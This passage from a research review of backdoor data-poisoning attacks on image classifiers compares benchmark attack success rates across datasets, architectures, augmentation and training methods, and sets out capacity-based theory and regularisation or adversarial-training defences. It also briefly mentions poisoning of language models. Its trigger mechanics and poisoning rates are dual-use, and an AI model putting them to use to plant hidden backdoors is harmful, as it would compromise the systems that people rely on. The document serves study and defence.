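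The two benchmarks also differ on a setting they share, Adap-Blend against ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with π = 5%. Wang and colleagues report an ASR of 95.4%, and Tajalli and colleagues report 53.9%. This gap of over 40 points is larger than many of the differences between datasets, so comparisons across papers need a lot of caution.

### What makes a dataset harder to attack

Researchers have tested the number of classes more directly than any other explanation. *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2024) added other people's faces to a set of face photographs, raising the number of classes from 20 to 50 in one experiment and from 100 to 400 in another. The target class and the number of poisoned images stayed the same. The attack performed almost as well with the added classes as without them.

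This is good evidence that extra classes don't by themselves weaken an attack. But it may not settle Pang and colleagues' argument, because the researchers report results by pairs of classes, and Pang and colleagues were concerned with the harder task of moving images from every class at once.

Results are very different when the attacker wants to be able to target any class. *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (2023) tested attacks on versions of ImageNet with about 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 classes, using 12,000 poisoned images each time. The ASR of a simpler baseline attack fell from 99.98% to 0.03% and then 0.02%, while that of the paper's own attack fell from 99.73% to 91.75% and then 47.31%. But the poisoned images had to cover every class, so there were about six per class in the smallest dataset and two in the largest. The number of training images also grew with the number of classes. The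 simpler attack may therefore have failed only because there were too few poisoned images per class to teach the network a trigger.

*Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024) reports that raising π from 1% to 10% helped more on datasets with more classes. The comparison used four existing datasets, including CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet, which differ in many ways besides the number of classes.

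The effect of image size is harder to judge. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) compared CIFAR-10 with 4,242 higher-resolution photographs of flowers (224×224 pixels). But the flower dataset also has five classes instead of ten and about a twelfth as many images, so image size may not explain a difference in attack success. A better test would shrink one set of photographs to several sizes and keep the trigger at the same fraction of the image. Neither Pang and colleagues nor Tajalli and colleagues did this.

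The effect of the number of classes is also hard to separate from that of the number of examples per class. CIFAR-100 has more classes than CIFAR-10 but only 500 training images in each, compared with 5,000, so the same number of poisoned images makes up a much larger share of the target class. Narcissus scored 98.9% on CIFAR-10 with 3% of the target class poisoned but only 70.9% on CIFAR-100 with 70% poisoned, although a larger share might be expected to help a clean-label attack. Researchers could separate the two factors by cutting CIFAR-10 to 500 images per class while keeping all ten classes.

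SSBA may have done better on GTSRB than on CIFAR-10 because images within a GTSRB class vary less. Traffic signs of one type look much alike, while photographs of birds differ in pose, background and species, so a faint trigger may stand out more among the signs. This is only a guess, since Wang and colleagues didn't measure variety within classes.

The evidence about the variety of the poisoned images themselves is better. *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-world Scenarios* (2023) compares two kinds of restricted attacker on CIFAR-10. One could poison images from only one class, and the other had no access to the training data and had to use images from elsewhere. The attacker without access consistently got a higher attack success rate. The paper suggests this is because images from elsewhere are more varied, so the network sees the trigger against more backgrounds.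 That fits the result, but the images also came from different sources, which could itself explain the difference.

The table below collects the clearest reversals, with the other differences that could account for them.

| Attack | Where it was strong | Where it was weak | What else differed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Backdoor, 80% transparent | 100% on CIFAR-10 | 11.4% on the ImageNet subset | Image size and share of the picture covered | Pang and colleagues |
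| Small patch in the middle | Tiny ImageNet | About 10% on MNIST and CIFAR-10, in most networks | Number of classes, image content | Abad and colleagues |
| BppAttack, π = 0.3% | 88.0% on CIFAR-100 | 4.7% on Tiny ImageNet | Image size, number of classes, number of images | Tajalli and colleagues |
| Narcissus, π = 0.3% | 99.0% on Tiny ImageNet | 13.6% on Imagenette | Trigger three times as strong, ten times as many poisoned images | Tajalli and colleagues |
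| Adap-Patch, CIFAR-10 | 92.2% at π = 0.3% | 30.1% at π = 5% | Only π; on CIFAR-100 the same increase raised ASR from 3.0% to 66.7% | Tajalli and colleagues |
| SSBA, π = 0.5% | 86.2% on GTSRB | 48.3% on CIFAR-10 | Number of classes, variety within classes | Wang and colleagues |

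## How success varies with the architecture and the training method

The choice of network greatly affects an attack's success when the attacker poisons only a little data, but the effect is small when the attacker poisons a lot. The most detailed figures come from Wu, Chen and colleagues, in the *Supplementary Material of “BackdoorBench”* (2022), an earlier version of their benchmark. They ran eight attacks on five convolutional networks, all trained on CIFAR-10 with the same general settings.

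The table covers seven of the attacks. SIG adds faint stripes to images of the target class, Label-Consistent is Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack, and Input-aware generates a different trigger for each image.

| ASR in % at π = 10% / 1% | PreAct-ResNet18 | VGG-19 | DenseNet-161 | MobileNetV3 | EfficientNet-B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 95.0 / 74.7 | 95.9 / 84.0 | 89.7 / 16.3 | 93.4 / 3.3 | 9.5 / 3.8 |
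| Blended | 99.9 / 94.9 | 99.1 / 89.5 | 98.8 / 79.3 | 98.8 / 87.1 | 87.8 / 10.9 |
| SIG | 98.3 / 83.4 | 99.8 / 83.8 | 98.7 / 82.7 | 98.7 / 80.8 | 99.7 / 3.9 |
| Label-Consistent | 99.9 / 90.6 | 97.5 / 12.8 | 78.1 / 5.3 | 98.7 / 6.1 | 1.6 / 6.2 |
| SSBA | 97.9 / 73.4 | 91.9 / 11.0 | 84.1 / 6.6 | 85.1 / 9.7 | 24.4 / 4.5 |
| Input-aware | 98.3 / 79.2 | 94.6 / 58.1 | 94.4 / 66.4 | 89.2 / 90.7 | 95.0 / 5.5 |
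| WaNet | 89.7 / 12.6 | 88.9 / 1.7 | 73.8 / 2.2 | 70.9 / 1.7 | 7.9 / 2.4 |
| *Clean accuracy with no attack* | *93.9* | *91.4* | *86.8* | *84.4* | *64.7* |

With 10% of the data poisoned, BadNets scored between 90% and 96% on four of the five networks. With 1% poisoned, it scored 84.0% on VGG-19 and 3.3% on MobileNetV3. The order of the networks from easy to hard varies with the attack. SIG scored between 81% and 84% on the same four networks at 1%, and Input-aware scored highest on MobileNetV3.

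An attack can also go from failing to succeeding suddenly as more of the data is poisoned. On VGG-19, WaNet's ASR was 4.0% with 5% of the data poisoned and 88.9% with 10%. Chance may account for part of this increase, since WaNet's results varied widely between random seeds in Tajalli and colleagues' experiments. Wu and colleagues repeated only their PreAct-ResNet18 runs, using five seeds, and found little variation in most cases.

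EfficientNet-B3's apparent strong resistance to Trojan attacks may be due to poor training rather than its architecture. Wu and colleagues report that it reached only 64.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without any attack, so the training settings probably didn't suit it. A network that recognises ordinary images poorly may also recognise a trigger poorly.

In the 2024 version of the benchmark, Wu and colleagues compared attacks on PreAct-ResNet18, VGG-19 and ConvNeXt-tiny, a more recent convolutional network, with 1% of the data poisoned. Blended did about equally well on all three. BadNets did best on VGG-19, while SSBA, WaNet and BppAttack generally did worst there.

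Wu and colleagues looked for the backdoor inside each network by feeding it equal numbers of clean and poisoned images. For each neuron, they found the images that activated it most and calculated what share of them were poisoned. A layer's score was the highest share among its neurons. The scores closely followed the attack success rate, and in VGG-19 they were sometimes low even in the last layers. VGG-19 is the only one of the three networks without residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output so that a signal can bypass the layer. Wu and colleagues suggest that these connections may amplify the backdoor's signal.

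Their 2022 figures suggest this can't be the whole explanation. DenseNet-161 and MobileNetV3 also have connections that bypass layers, yet SSBA did slightly worse on them than on VGG-19 at 1%. A better test would be to remove the residual connections from one network and change nothing else.

### Which poisoned images a network learns, and how fast

When only a few images carry the trigger, it matters which ones they are. Wu and colleagues compared random choice with three rules based on the predictions of a clean network. The rules picked the images with the lowest confidence in the true class, the most evenly spread predictions, or the smallest gap between the two most likely classes. In tests of four attacks on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, none of the three rules reliably beat random choice. At π = 1%, random choice and the smallest-gap rule generally did best, while at 10% most of the rules gave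 similar results.

They also found that the loss usually fell faster during training on poisoned images than on clean ones, and faster still with more poisoned images or a stronger trigger. They explain this using the gradient, the direction in which an image would change the weights. Poisoned images all push the network towards one class, so their gradients should be more alike than those of clean images, which push it towards ten. For each weight, they divided the square of the average gradient across images by the gradient's variance. This ratio was much higher for poisoned images, especially early in training.

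At a poisoning rate (π) of 0.1%, the ratio was still high, but there were too few poisoned images (only 50 in CIFAR-10) to dominate the updates. On PreAct-ResNet18, when the poisoning rate rose from 0.1% to 0.5%, the attack success rate (ASR) rose from 56.1% to 93.3% for Blended and from 1.2% to 50.1% for BadNets.

### Cropping and flipping

In some runs, BadNets was an exception to this fast learning. The loss on its poisoned images fell more slowly than the loss on clean images, although ASR ended up high. Wu and colleagues think the cause was data augmentation, which randomly alters each training image. Their patch was a white 3×3 square in the bottom right corner, where a random crop can easily remove it.

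The usual crop for CIFAR-10 adds a four-pixel border on each side and cuts out a random 32×32 window. The window has nine possible positions in each direction, and the whole patch survives in five of them, so it stays intact in 25 of 81 crops, or 31%. It disappears completely in 32 of 81, or 40%, and these images still have the attacker's label. Test images are not cropped, so the patch is always there when the experimenter measures ASR. This would explain a high training loss alongside a high ASR.

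The crop may also explain part of a large disagreement between studies. BadNets reached an attack success rate of only 50.1% here with 0.5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, while Tajalli and colleagues measured 100% with 0.3% poisoned. Repeating the runs with the patch moved a few pixels inwards would show how much the crop matters.

Another of their results looks like an effect of training on horizontally flipped images. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with a patch in the top left corner also responded to one in the top right, but not to one in either bottom corner. Flipping would cause this because it moves a patch sideways but never down. The effect disappeared on CIFAR-100, so this explanation works only if the CIFAR-100 networks were trained without flipping.

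It is unclear which augmentation the benchmark used. In 2022, Wu and colleagues wrote that they used basic training without tricks such as augmentation. In 2024, they again described their training as basic but attributed BadNets' slow learning to augmentation. They may have counted cropping and flipping as basic. Neither version compares the same attack with and without augmentation, as a controlled test would.

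### Patch size, position and pooling

In *Backdoor Attacks in Neural Networks*, a thesis at Delft University of Technology, Koffas (2021) tested attacks on images, text and sound. A larger trigger almost always raised the attack success rate (ASR). The effect of the trigger's position was less consistent and depended on the network.

In the 2022 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, with 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, enlarging the BadNets patch from one pixel to 5×5 raised ASR from 64.6% to 97.9% on PreAct-ResNet18 and from 76.4% to 97.0% on VGG-19. The gains on GTSRB were much smaller, from 92.3% to 97.5% on PreAct-ResNet18 and from 89.0% to 96.4% on VGG-19. Cropping may explain some of the effect on CIFAR-10, because the usual crop keeps a single corner pixel 31% of the time but keeps at least part of a 3×3 patch 60% of the time.

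SIG's results changed just as much when only the spacing of its stripes changed. On PreAct-ResNet18, ASR rose from 48.3% with the widest stripes to 97.2% with the narrowest, although the stripes were equally strong. Changing the settings of other attacks had less predictable effects. On GTSRB with VGG-19, Input-aware's ASR fell from 89.0% to 60.1% and then rose to 89.6% as the area its trigger could cover grew.

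Koffas also found that global average pooling can change the effect of a trigger's position. This layer replaces each map of internal features with its average over the whole image, which discards where a feature appeared. In networks with this layer, Koffas could plant a backdoor with the trigger in one position and activate it with the trigger in another, without poisoning more data. But pooling doesn't always allow this. PreAct-ResNet18 normally ends with the same kind of layer, and a patch at the bottom of CIFAR-10 images still didn't activate a backdoor planted with a patch in the top left corner. The earlier layers may have produced different features for the two positions before the averaging.

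The thesis adds that networks that generalised well were less likely to be susceptible. EfficientNet-B3 had low accuracy but also low ASR, so this relationship probably holds only among networks that have learned the ordinary task properly.

### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and lets each patch exchange information with all the others. Subramanya, Saha and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers*, were among the first to plant backdoors in these networks. They found that standard tools for locating the pixels behind a decision highlighted the trigger in transformers but not in convolutional networks. *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing* (2022) found that transformers were at least as vulnerable as convolutional networks, and slightly more vulnerable to patch triggers.

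In the first version of BackdoorBench, Wu and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded about as often on ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, as on PreAct-ResNet18. With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the success rates on ViT-B/16 were 94.1% for BadNets, 99.7% for Blended and 97.6% for SSBA, all within one percentage point of those on PreAct-ResNet18. But these rates are close to the maximum, so a larger difference might appear with less poison. The transformer also started from weights trained on ImageNet, while the convolutional networks did not, and its images were enlarged from 32×32 to 224×224 pixels after the trigger was added.

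More recent results suggest that some transformers are harder to attack. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), BadNets failed on the two smaller of three vision transformers at π = 1%, so the researchers had to raise π to 10%. They planted the backdoor by fine-tuning a clean pretrained network, so the pretraining may have contributed to the failure.

*IU* (2026) reports a lower attack success rate on a vision transformer than on convolutional networks with the same π. At π = 0.62%, the success rate on the transformer was still 75.4%. But the researchers generated the trigger with a convolutional network, which gave the attack an advantage on the other convolutional networks. A fair comparison would also include a trigger generated with a transformer.

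The size of a transformer's patches may matter too. *Backdoor Vectors* (2025) found that ViT-L-14 resisted its attacks better than ViT-B-32. The researchers suspect this is because their 22×22-pixel trigger can fit inside one of ViT-B-32's 32×32 patches but is too big for ViT-L-14's 14×14 patches. But ViT-L-14 is also a larger model. They could test their explanation by changing only the trigger's size, or its position relative to the patch boundaries, within one architecture.

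### Self-supervised and adversarial training

In self-supervised pretraining, a network learns features from images without labels, for example by predicting hidden parts of an image, so it can't learn to connect a trigger with the attacker's label at this stage. *BadRes* (2022) found that BEiT, a transformer pretrained this way, partly resisted pasted patches but was less resistant to Blended's whole-image trigger. Another attack using the same triggers as BadNets still reached a 90% success rate. Distillation, in which one network learns from another's outputs, also lowered the success of BadNets and Blended in the transformer DeiT.

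DBD, a defence in the 2022 benchmark, first trains the feature layers without labels. It then trains a classifier on those features, treats images with a high loss as suspicious, and retrains the whole network without the suspicious images' labels. On PreAct-ResNet18 at π = 10%, Wu and colleagues found that DBD cut BadNets' ASR from 95.0% to 1.3% but left Blended's at almost 100%. SSBA's ASR fell from 94.9% to 11.3% at π = 5%, but rose from 97.9% to 99.5% at π = 10%. This may be because whole-image triggers give poisoned images similar features even when the network is trained without labels.

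On EfficientNet-B3, DBD raised attack success instead of lowering it as intended. BadNets' ASR rose from 9.5% to 94.3% and SSBA's from 24.4% to 99.3%, while clean accuracy fell slightly. This is good evidence that EfficientNet-B3 can learn both backdoors and that the ordinary training settings had prevented it from doing so. However, DBD changes several steps at once, so the self-supervised step may not be the cause.

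Adversarial training, which trains a network on images with small changes chosen to raise its loss, could also either strengthen or weaken backdoors. A network that learns to ignore such changes might also ignore a faint trigger, but it might rely more on a bold patch, which a small change can't hide. Zhao and Wressnegger argue in *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning* that a defence during training doesn't need to separate poisoned images strictly from clean ones, which is hard when a trigger is entangled with ordinary features. Researchers could isolate the effect of adversarial training by training the same network on the same poisoned images with and without it, using both faint and bold triggers.

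### Fine-tuning and training from scratch

Schwarzschild and colleagues' 2020 warning about test conditions also covered how the victim's network is trained. Their benchmark has separate tests for transfer learning and training from scratch, each with 100 batches of poisoned images. Separate tests can show whether an attack works in only one of these settings, which a single overall score could hide.

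Later studies have found further reasons to consider pretrained networks separately from those trained from scratch. One is that small patches gave weak results when Abad and colleagues used transfer learning. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* points out that a pretrained network has already learned its ordinary task before it is trained on the trigger, so the two kinds of knowledge start out separate. A network trained from scratch has to learn both together. But these studies don't directly estimate how much the starting weights matter, because they don't train the same network both ways on the same poisoned data.

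Fine-tuning can also be used as a defence after an attack. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored PreAct-ResNet18 networks on a set of clean images 5% the size of the original training set. With π = 10%, this cut BadNets' ASR from 95.0% to 1.5%, but Blended's only from 99.9% to 96.1%. More poison sometimes made a backdoor easier to remove. After fine-tuning, Label-Consistent had an ASR of 96.3% when π was 5%, but 11.3% when π was 10%.

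Wu and colleagues explain this by how well each network fitted clean data before fine-tuning. Accuracy on the fine-tuning images was only 92% at π = 10%, but it was already 99% at π = 5%, so little error remained to drive changes to the weights.

Label-Consistent fits poorly because it alters only images of the target class. That class makes up exactly 10% of CIFAR-10, so at π = 10% the training set has no clean images of it. The network's clean accuracy was 84.6%, about what it would score if it misclassified every clean image of the target class and did normally on the rest. The same happened with SIG. These two attacks' high ASRs at 10% therefore came with a loss of accuracy that any owner would notice. Fine-tuning gave the network its first clean examples of the class, which probably helped to weaken the backdoor. But Input-aware isn't a clean-label attack, and its ASR after fine-tuning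 also fell, from 89.3% at π = 5% to 1.7% at π = 10%, so something else must be involved.

### Separating architecture from training

Many of these comparisons are confounded, meaning that something else changed along with the factor of interest. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) is typical. Its WideResNet used the same training settings as its ResNet-18, but its ConvNeXt V2 and vision transformer used the AdamW optimiser with a learning rate of 0.001. This was reasonable for testing a backdoor detector on several architectures, but a difference in ASR between the two pairs of models could come from the architecture, the optimiser or the learning rate.

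The same problem occurs with language models. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) measured an ASR of 95.2% on GPT-2, 89.5% on LLaMA2-7B, 89.1% on Mistral-7B and 85.7% on TinyLlama. It attributed the differences to architecture, but the models also differ in size and pretraining text.

Using identical settings for every network doesn't fully solve this, because settings that suit one may be bad for another. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the backdoored ViT-B/16 on clean data with the settings they used for convolutional networks, BadNets' ASR fell from 94.1% to 8.8%, but clean accuracy also fell, from 94.6% to 42.0%, so the defence wasn't successful.

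A factorial experiment can separate the effects by testing every combination of the factors. Suppose a researcher trains a ResNet with learning rate A and no cropping, and a vision transformer with learning rate B and cropping. ASR is 98% for the ResNet and 74% for the transformer. The researcher can't attribute the 24-point gap to architecture alone, because the learning rate and cropping also differ. The table adds the six missing combinations, with invented numbers.

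| ASR in % (invented) | Rate A, no cropping | Rate A, cropping | Rate B, no cropping | Rate B, cropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 98 | 80 | 92 | 76 |
| Vision transformer | 97 | 78 | 91 | 74 |

The two networks differ by 1, 2, 1 and 2 points in the four columns, so architecture accounts for an average difference of only 1.5 points. Calculated the same way, the average difference is 17.5 points for cropping and 5 for the learning rate. If the difference between the networks varied a lot from column to column, the average would be misleading, and the researcher would have to report that the effect of architecture depends on the training.

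A real version should give both networks the same poisoned images and the same kind of starting weights, either pretrained or random. It should try enough learning rates to include a good one for each network, judged by clean accuracy, not ASR. It should also test several poison fractions, because at 10% most attacks succeed on almost any properly trained network. Two architectures, two learning rates, cropping on or off, three poison fractions and five random seeds would require 120 attacked networks, far fewer than Abad and colleagues trained.

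## The view that spare capacity makes backdoors possible

Most neural networks can fit far more than their task requires. On one view, this spare capacity makes Trojan attacks possible because the network can learn the attacker's rule as well as its ordinary task. A network with no spare capacity could learn to respond to the trigger only by getting some ordinary inputs wrong, which its owner might notice.

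In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) prove that, in a simplified setting, a backdoor attack is possible exactly when the model has spare capacity of a particular kind.

### Memorisation capacity

Their setting has two classes of input and a fixed family of models H, such as all linear classifiers. They assume that some model h* in H labels every input correctly and that neither class is very rare. The attacker uses dirty-label poisoning, with a trigger that doesn't change an input's true label. The learner then picks a model from H that makes as few errors as possible on the whole training set.

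Memorisation capacity is the number of extra rules that H can hold on top of h*. H can memorise k separate, non-empty sets of inputs if, for every way of assigning one label to each set, it contains a model that gives the inputs in each set their assigned label and still agrees with h* on ordinary data with probability 1. The memorisation capacity is the largest k for which such sets exist. With two labels and k = 3, H needs a suitable model for each of the eight possible labellings. The sets must consist of inputs that practically never occur in ordinary data, because otherwise a model couldn't relabel them and still agree with h*.

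An attacker needs a set of this kind that consists of all the non-target inputs with a trigger added. Manoj and Blum prove that a successful attack exists if and only if H can memorise at least one such set. If H can memorise k of them, the attacker can plant k backdoors at once, each with its own trigger.

The proof that capacity is enough runs as follows. H contains a model that makes no errors on the clean or the poisoned examples, so the learner will pick such a model. A model that makes no errors on a large enough sample will rarely make errors on new inputs of the same kind. This applies to clean inputs, so ACC is high, and to triggered inputs, so ASR is high.

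On the order of (VC + log(1/δ)) ÷ ε poisoned examples are enough to achieve an ASR of at least 1 − ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Here VC is the VC dimension of H, the largest number of points that models in H can label in every possible way. The VC dimension is also an upper limit on memorisation capacity.

The theorem implies that a model needs some spare capacity for an attack to be possible. It doesn't imply that models with more capacity are easier to attack, because the number of poisoned examples it guarantees to be enough rises with the VC dimension.

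### A direction that the data don't use

The clearest example is a linear classifier. Suppose images have three pixels and the third is always dark, with a value of 0. The correct model ignores this pixel and gives images scores between −5 and 5, where a positive score means the target class. A backdoored model keeps the correct weights for the other two pixels but gives the third a weight of 10. Scores for clean images are unchanged, since 10 × 0 = 0. The trigger sets the third pixel to 1, which adds 10 to an image's score, so even an image that scored −5 now scores 5 and is classified as the target class.

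If images have d pixels but the data lie in a subspace of only s dimensions, the memorisation capacity is at least d − s, because each unused direction can hold its own trigger. In MNIST, for example, a corner pixel that is always dark is an unused direction.

The attacker doesn't need to know which directions the data leave unused. Manoj and Blum show that a random direction will probably work if d is large enough compared with s. On average, a random trigger of length 1 has a squared length of s/d inside the data's subspace. With s = 10 and d = 10,000, that part has a length of about 0.03. This is too short to move an image across the true boundary unless the image was already very close to it, and nearly all the trigger lies in directions that clean images don't use.

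A linear classifier may have no spare capacity if the data leave no gaps. Manoj and Blum consider data that fill a solid convex region and boundaries that pass through the origin. Any tilt of the boundary would misclassify some ordinary inputs, so the memorisation capacity is zero and no attack can succeed.

A more flexible model can have spare capacity even when the data fill the whole space. Suppose the inputs are spread over the interval from 0 to 1, the true label switches once along it, and the learner's models may switch up to seven times. Changing the label at a single point takes two switches, so the six spare switches are enough to memorise three points. An attacker could exploit this only with a trigger that turns every input into the same point, which ordinary image triggers don't do.

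### Limits on the weights

In the three-pixel example, a trigger ten times weaker would work just as well if the third pixel had a weight of 100. But most training methods discourage large weights by adding a penalty for them to the loss. This is called regularisation, and the strength of the penalty is usually written λ.

Manoj and Blum show that a limit on the weights can block a weak trigger. Let γ be the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest clean data. Suppose training requires every score to be at least 1 on the correct side of zero and limits the length of the weight vector w to 1/γ, just enough to separate the clean data. To fit the poisoned data as well, the model must give some non-target image a score of −1 or lower without the trigger and 1 or higher with it, so the trigger must add at least 2. A trigger of strength α can add at most α times the length of w. Given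 the limit on w, that is at most α/γ, so the model can fit the poisoned data only if α is at least 2γ.

With a weaker trigger and enough poisoned examples, the learner can't fit the whole training set, which may alert its owner. However, the theorem doesn't determine which examples the model will get wrong, so it doesn't guarantee that the backdoor will fail.

### Adversarial training and filtering

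Adversarial training can also stop a model from fitting both the clean and the poisoned data. Suppose the learner requires the model to keep each training image's label under every trigger the attacker might use. The model must then still classify a clean 1 as a 1 when the attacker's trigger is added, but the poisoned copies of other 1s carry the same trigger and the label 0, so no model can fit both. Manoj and Blum prove that, with enough data, the learner will get either a model that resists all the permitted triggers or an error high enough to reveal the poisoning. They assume that the learner knows the set of possible triggers and can minimise this stricter kind of error.

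They tested the idea on MNIST with a small convolutional network and an X-shaped trigger in the top left corner. Adversarial training covered changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the trigger stayed within that limit. The table gives their results for the target digit 0, with π as a share of the whole training set. Robust error is the share of training images that the network gets wrong after the worst small change the researchers could find.

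| π | ASR, ordinary training | ASR, adversarial training | Robust error, adversarial training | ACC, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 9% | 98% |
| 5% | 100% | 0% | 13% | 97% |
| 15% | 100% | 1% | 24% | 97% |
| 20% | 100% | 0% | 27% | 97% |
| 30% | 100% | 5% | 41% | 94% |

The other nine target digits gave similar results, and ASR after adversarial training never exceeded 6%. Robust error rose by roughly the share of poisoned images, which suggests the network did not learn most of their false labels.

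This is good evidence that adversarial training can defeat a faint trigger, at least on MNIST. The researchers didn't test a bold trigger outside the 0.3 limit. The result also complicates the capacity view, because the architecture was the same in both columns. The network had room for the backdoor, and the training objective determined whether the network learned it.

Manoj and Blum also prove that learning a robust model from poisoned data is nearly equivalent to filtering out the poisoned examples. If π is at most one third and a defender can filter out enough of the poison, adversarial training on the remaining data gives a robust model. Conversely, a method that learns robust models from poisoned data can serve as a filter. The defender splits the training set in half, trains a model on each half, and deletes the examples in each half that the other half's model gets wrong. The proof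 of this converse requires π to be at most one sixth and a learning method that tolerates twice as much poison as the data contain.

### How fast models learn a trigger

The theorems classify attacks as possible or impossible. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor learning curves*, measured how readily models of different complexity learn a backdoor. They train a model to minimise

loss on clean data + β × loss on poisoned data + λ × penalty on the weights

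and raise β from 0, where the poisoned data have no influence, to 1, where they count in full. The backdoor learning curve shows the loss on triggered test images at each value of β, measured against the attacker's label. If the curve drops steeply at small β, the model learns the backdoor easily.

They summarise the curve by its slope at β = 0. To compare models, they convert the slope to an angle, divide it by 90° and reverse the sign, which gives a number between −1 and 1. A value near 0 means the model hardly starts to learn the backdoor, and a value near 1 means it learns the backdoor very fast.

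In a linear model, if clean data don't use a direction, changing the weight along it has no effect on the clean loss, and only the penalty resists the change. The weight therefore starts to move towards the trigger at a speed roughly inversely proportional to λ, which is why λ affects the slope.

Cinà and colleagues trained classifiers on pairs of classes from three datasets, such as 7 and 1 from MNIST, airplane and frog from CIFAR-10, and tench (a fish) and truck from Imagenette. Each pair had 1,500 training images and 500 test images. Three of the classifiers were linear (a support vector machine, logistic regression and ridge regression), and the fourth was a support vector machine with a curved boundary. Their inputs were raw pixels on MNIST and features from a pretrained AlexNet on the other datasets. The researchers tried ten settings of each linear classifier and fifty of the one with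 a curved boundary, poisoning 1%, 10% or 20% of the training data.

The attack made the model classify each class as the other, which required a different trigger for each class. A linear model can't learn to swap two classes with one trigger, because the trigger changes every input's score by the same amount in the same direction. This is a simple case of a model that lacks the capacity for a particular backdoor.

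The models learned backdoors faster with weaker regularisation, more poisoned data, or a larger or more visible trigger. The linear classifiers' weights generally grew as the classifiers learned the backdoor. The flexible versions of the curved classifier could learn it without their weights growing, presumably because they already had enough capacity.

### The range of settings that resist attack

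Cinà and colleagues also found settings in which a model classified clean images accurately but the trigger had little effect. For the curved classifier, these settings combined strong regularisation with a smoother boundary. The model was flexible enough to learn the ordinary task, but not the backdoor as well. Cinà and colleagues write in one sentence that the linear classifiers resist the backdoor when regularisation is weak, but this is probably a slip, since it contradicts their other results and their advice to regularise as much as accuracy allows.

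The resistant range shrank with larger or more visible triggers. Manoj and Blum's inequality may explain this. The weight vector's length must be at least 2/α, where α is the trigger strength, so doubling the strength halves the minimum length. A shorter vector incurs a smaller regularisation penalty, so the model can then learn a backdoor that strong regularisation would have prevented with a weaker trigger.

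More poison has a similar effect because it increases the benefit of learning the trigger while the penalty stays the same. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (Granziol, 2026) derives a formula for this, using kernel ridge regression as a model of very wide neural networks. If the model treats the poisoned examples as nearly identical and they dominate its response to the trigger, they move its output by about π ÷ (λ + π) of the maximum possible amount, where π is the poisoned share of the training data, λ is the regularisation strength, and the kernel is scaled to 1. With λ = 0.1, this is 9% of the maximum when π is 1%, 50% when π is 10%, and 67% when π is 20%. With λ = 0.001, it is 91% when π is only 1%. Regularisation therefore raises the amount of poison an attacker needs, but the attacker can compensate by adding more.

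It is less clear how much accuracy on clean data a model must give up to resist backdoors. Cinà and colleagues describe the loss as negligible with the right settings. Granziol proves that penalising a model's sensitivity to small input changes weakens poisoning but also reduces how well the model can fit its training data. In his experiments with a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a stronger penalty always lowered test accuracy. The tasks may explain the difference. Telling a 7 from a 1 takes a very simple model, with far less flexibility than the backdoor needs. The gap is probably much narrower for a task with 100 classes.

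Ordinary tuning also appears able to find more resistant settings. In *Mithridates*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023) measured the smallest fraction of poisoned training data at which a model's success on a backdoor task starts to rise rapidly. They then searched for training settings that raised this threshold while keeping accuracy high. On several image and text tasks, the settings they found increased resistance to multiple types of attack three- to fivefold, with a small loss of accuracy. This supports the advice to tune for resistance, but the search covered training settings in general, so lower capacity may not explain all of the improvement.

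### Deep networks fit the pattern less clearly

Cinà and colleagues also fine-tuned pretrained ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50 on all ten Imagenette classes. They treated a larger network or more epochs (passes through the training data) as greater complexity. The attack's target for each class was the next class in the list.

| π | Epochs | ResNet-18: ASR / ACC | ResNet-18: slope | ResNet-50: ASR / ACC | ResNet-50: slope |
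|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 41.6% / 95.9% | 0.9955 | 72.0% / 97.8% | 0.9965 |
| 5% | 50 | 52.6% / 97.4% | 0.9986 | 80.7% / 98.8% | 0.9992 |
| 15% | 10 | 88.0% / 95.7% | 0.9955 | 94.4% / 98.3% | 0.9966 |
| 15% | 50 | 88.9% / 97.2% | 0.9987 | 95.1% / 98.9% | 0.9992 |

Attack success rate (ASR) was higher in the larger network, ResNet-50, and after longer training, as the capacity view predicts. But the two networks started from different pretrained weights, and ResNet-50 was also better at the ordinary task, so it may have learned everything better. Training a network for 50 epochs instead of 10 adds no weights. The researchers argue that it still increases effective capacity, because longer training lets the network form a more complex decision function. That is reasonable, but it makes capacity hard to distinguish from training time.

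The slope is not much help in predicting ASR for ResNet-18. After ten epochs, it was 0.9955 at both poison fractions, although ASR was 41.6% at one and 88.0% at the other. In the study's preprint, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) recommended the slope as a quick way to compare settings without retraining on poisoned data each time. This may work for the simpler classifiers, but for deep networks the slope has to be estimated by retraining, and it barely varies.

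Attacks on larger models don't always seem to need fewer poisoned samples, either. Seddik and Seddik cite a 2025 study of language models by Souly, Rando and colleagues, in which attacks needed a nearly constant number of poisoned samples across model sizes.

### What capacity leaves unexplained

A network with spare capacity can represent the backdoor but may not learn it during training. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, for example, EfficientNet-B3 learned the BadNets backdoor only after the DBD defence changed its training.

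Defenders of the capacity view have a partial answer for dirty-label attacks. The poisoned images have false labels, and a network has to learn those labels to fit its training set perfectly. A network with enough capacity will learn them if training continues for long enough.

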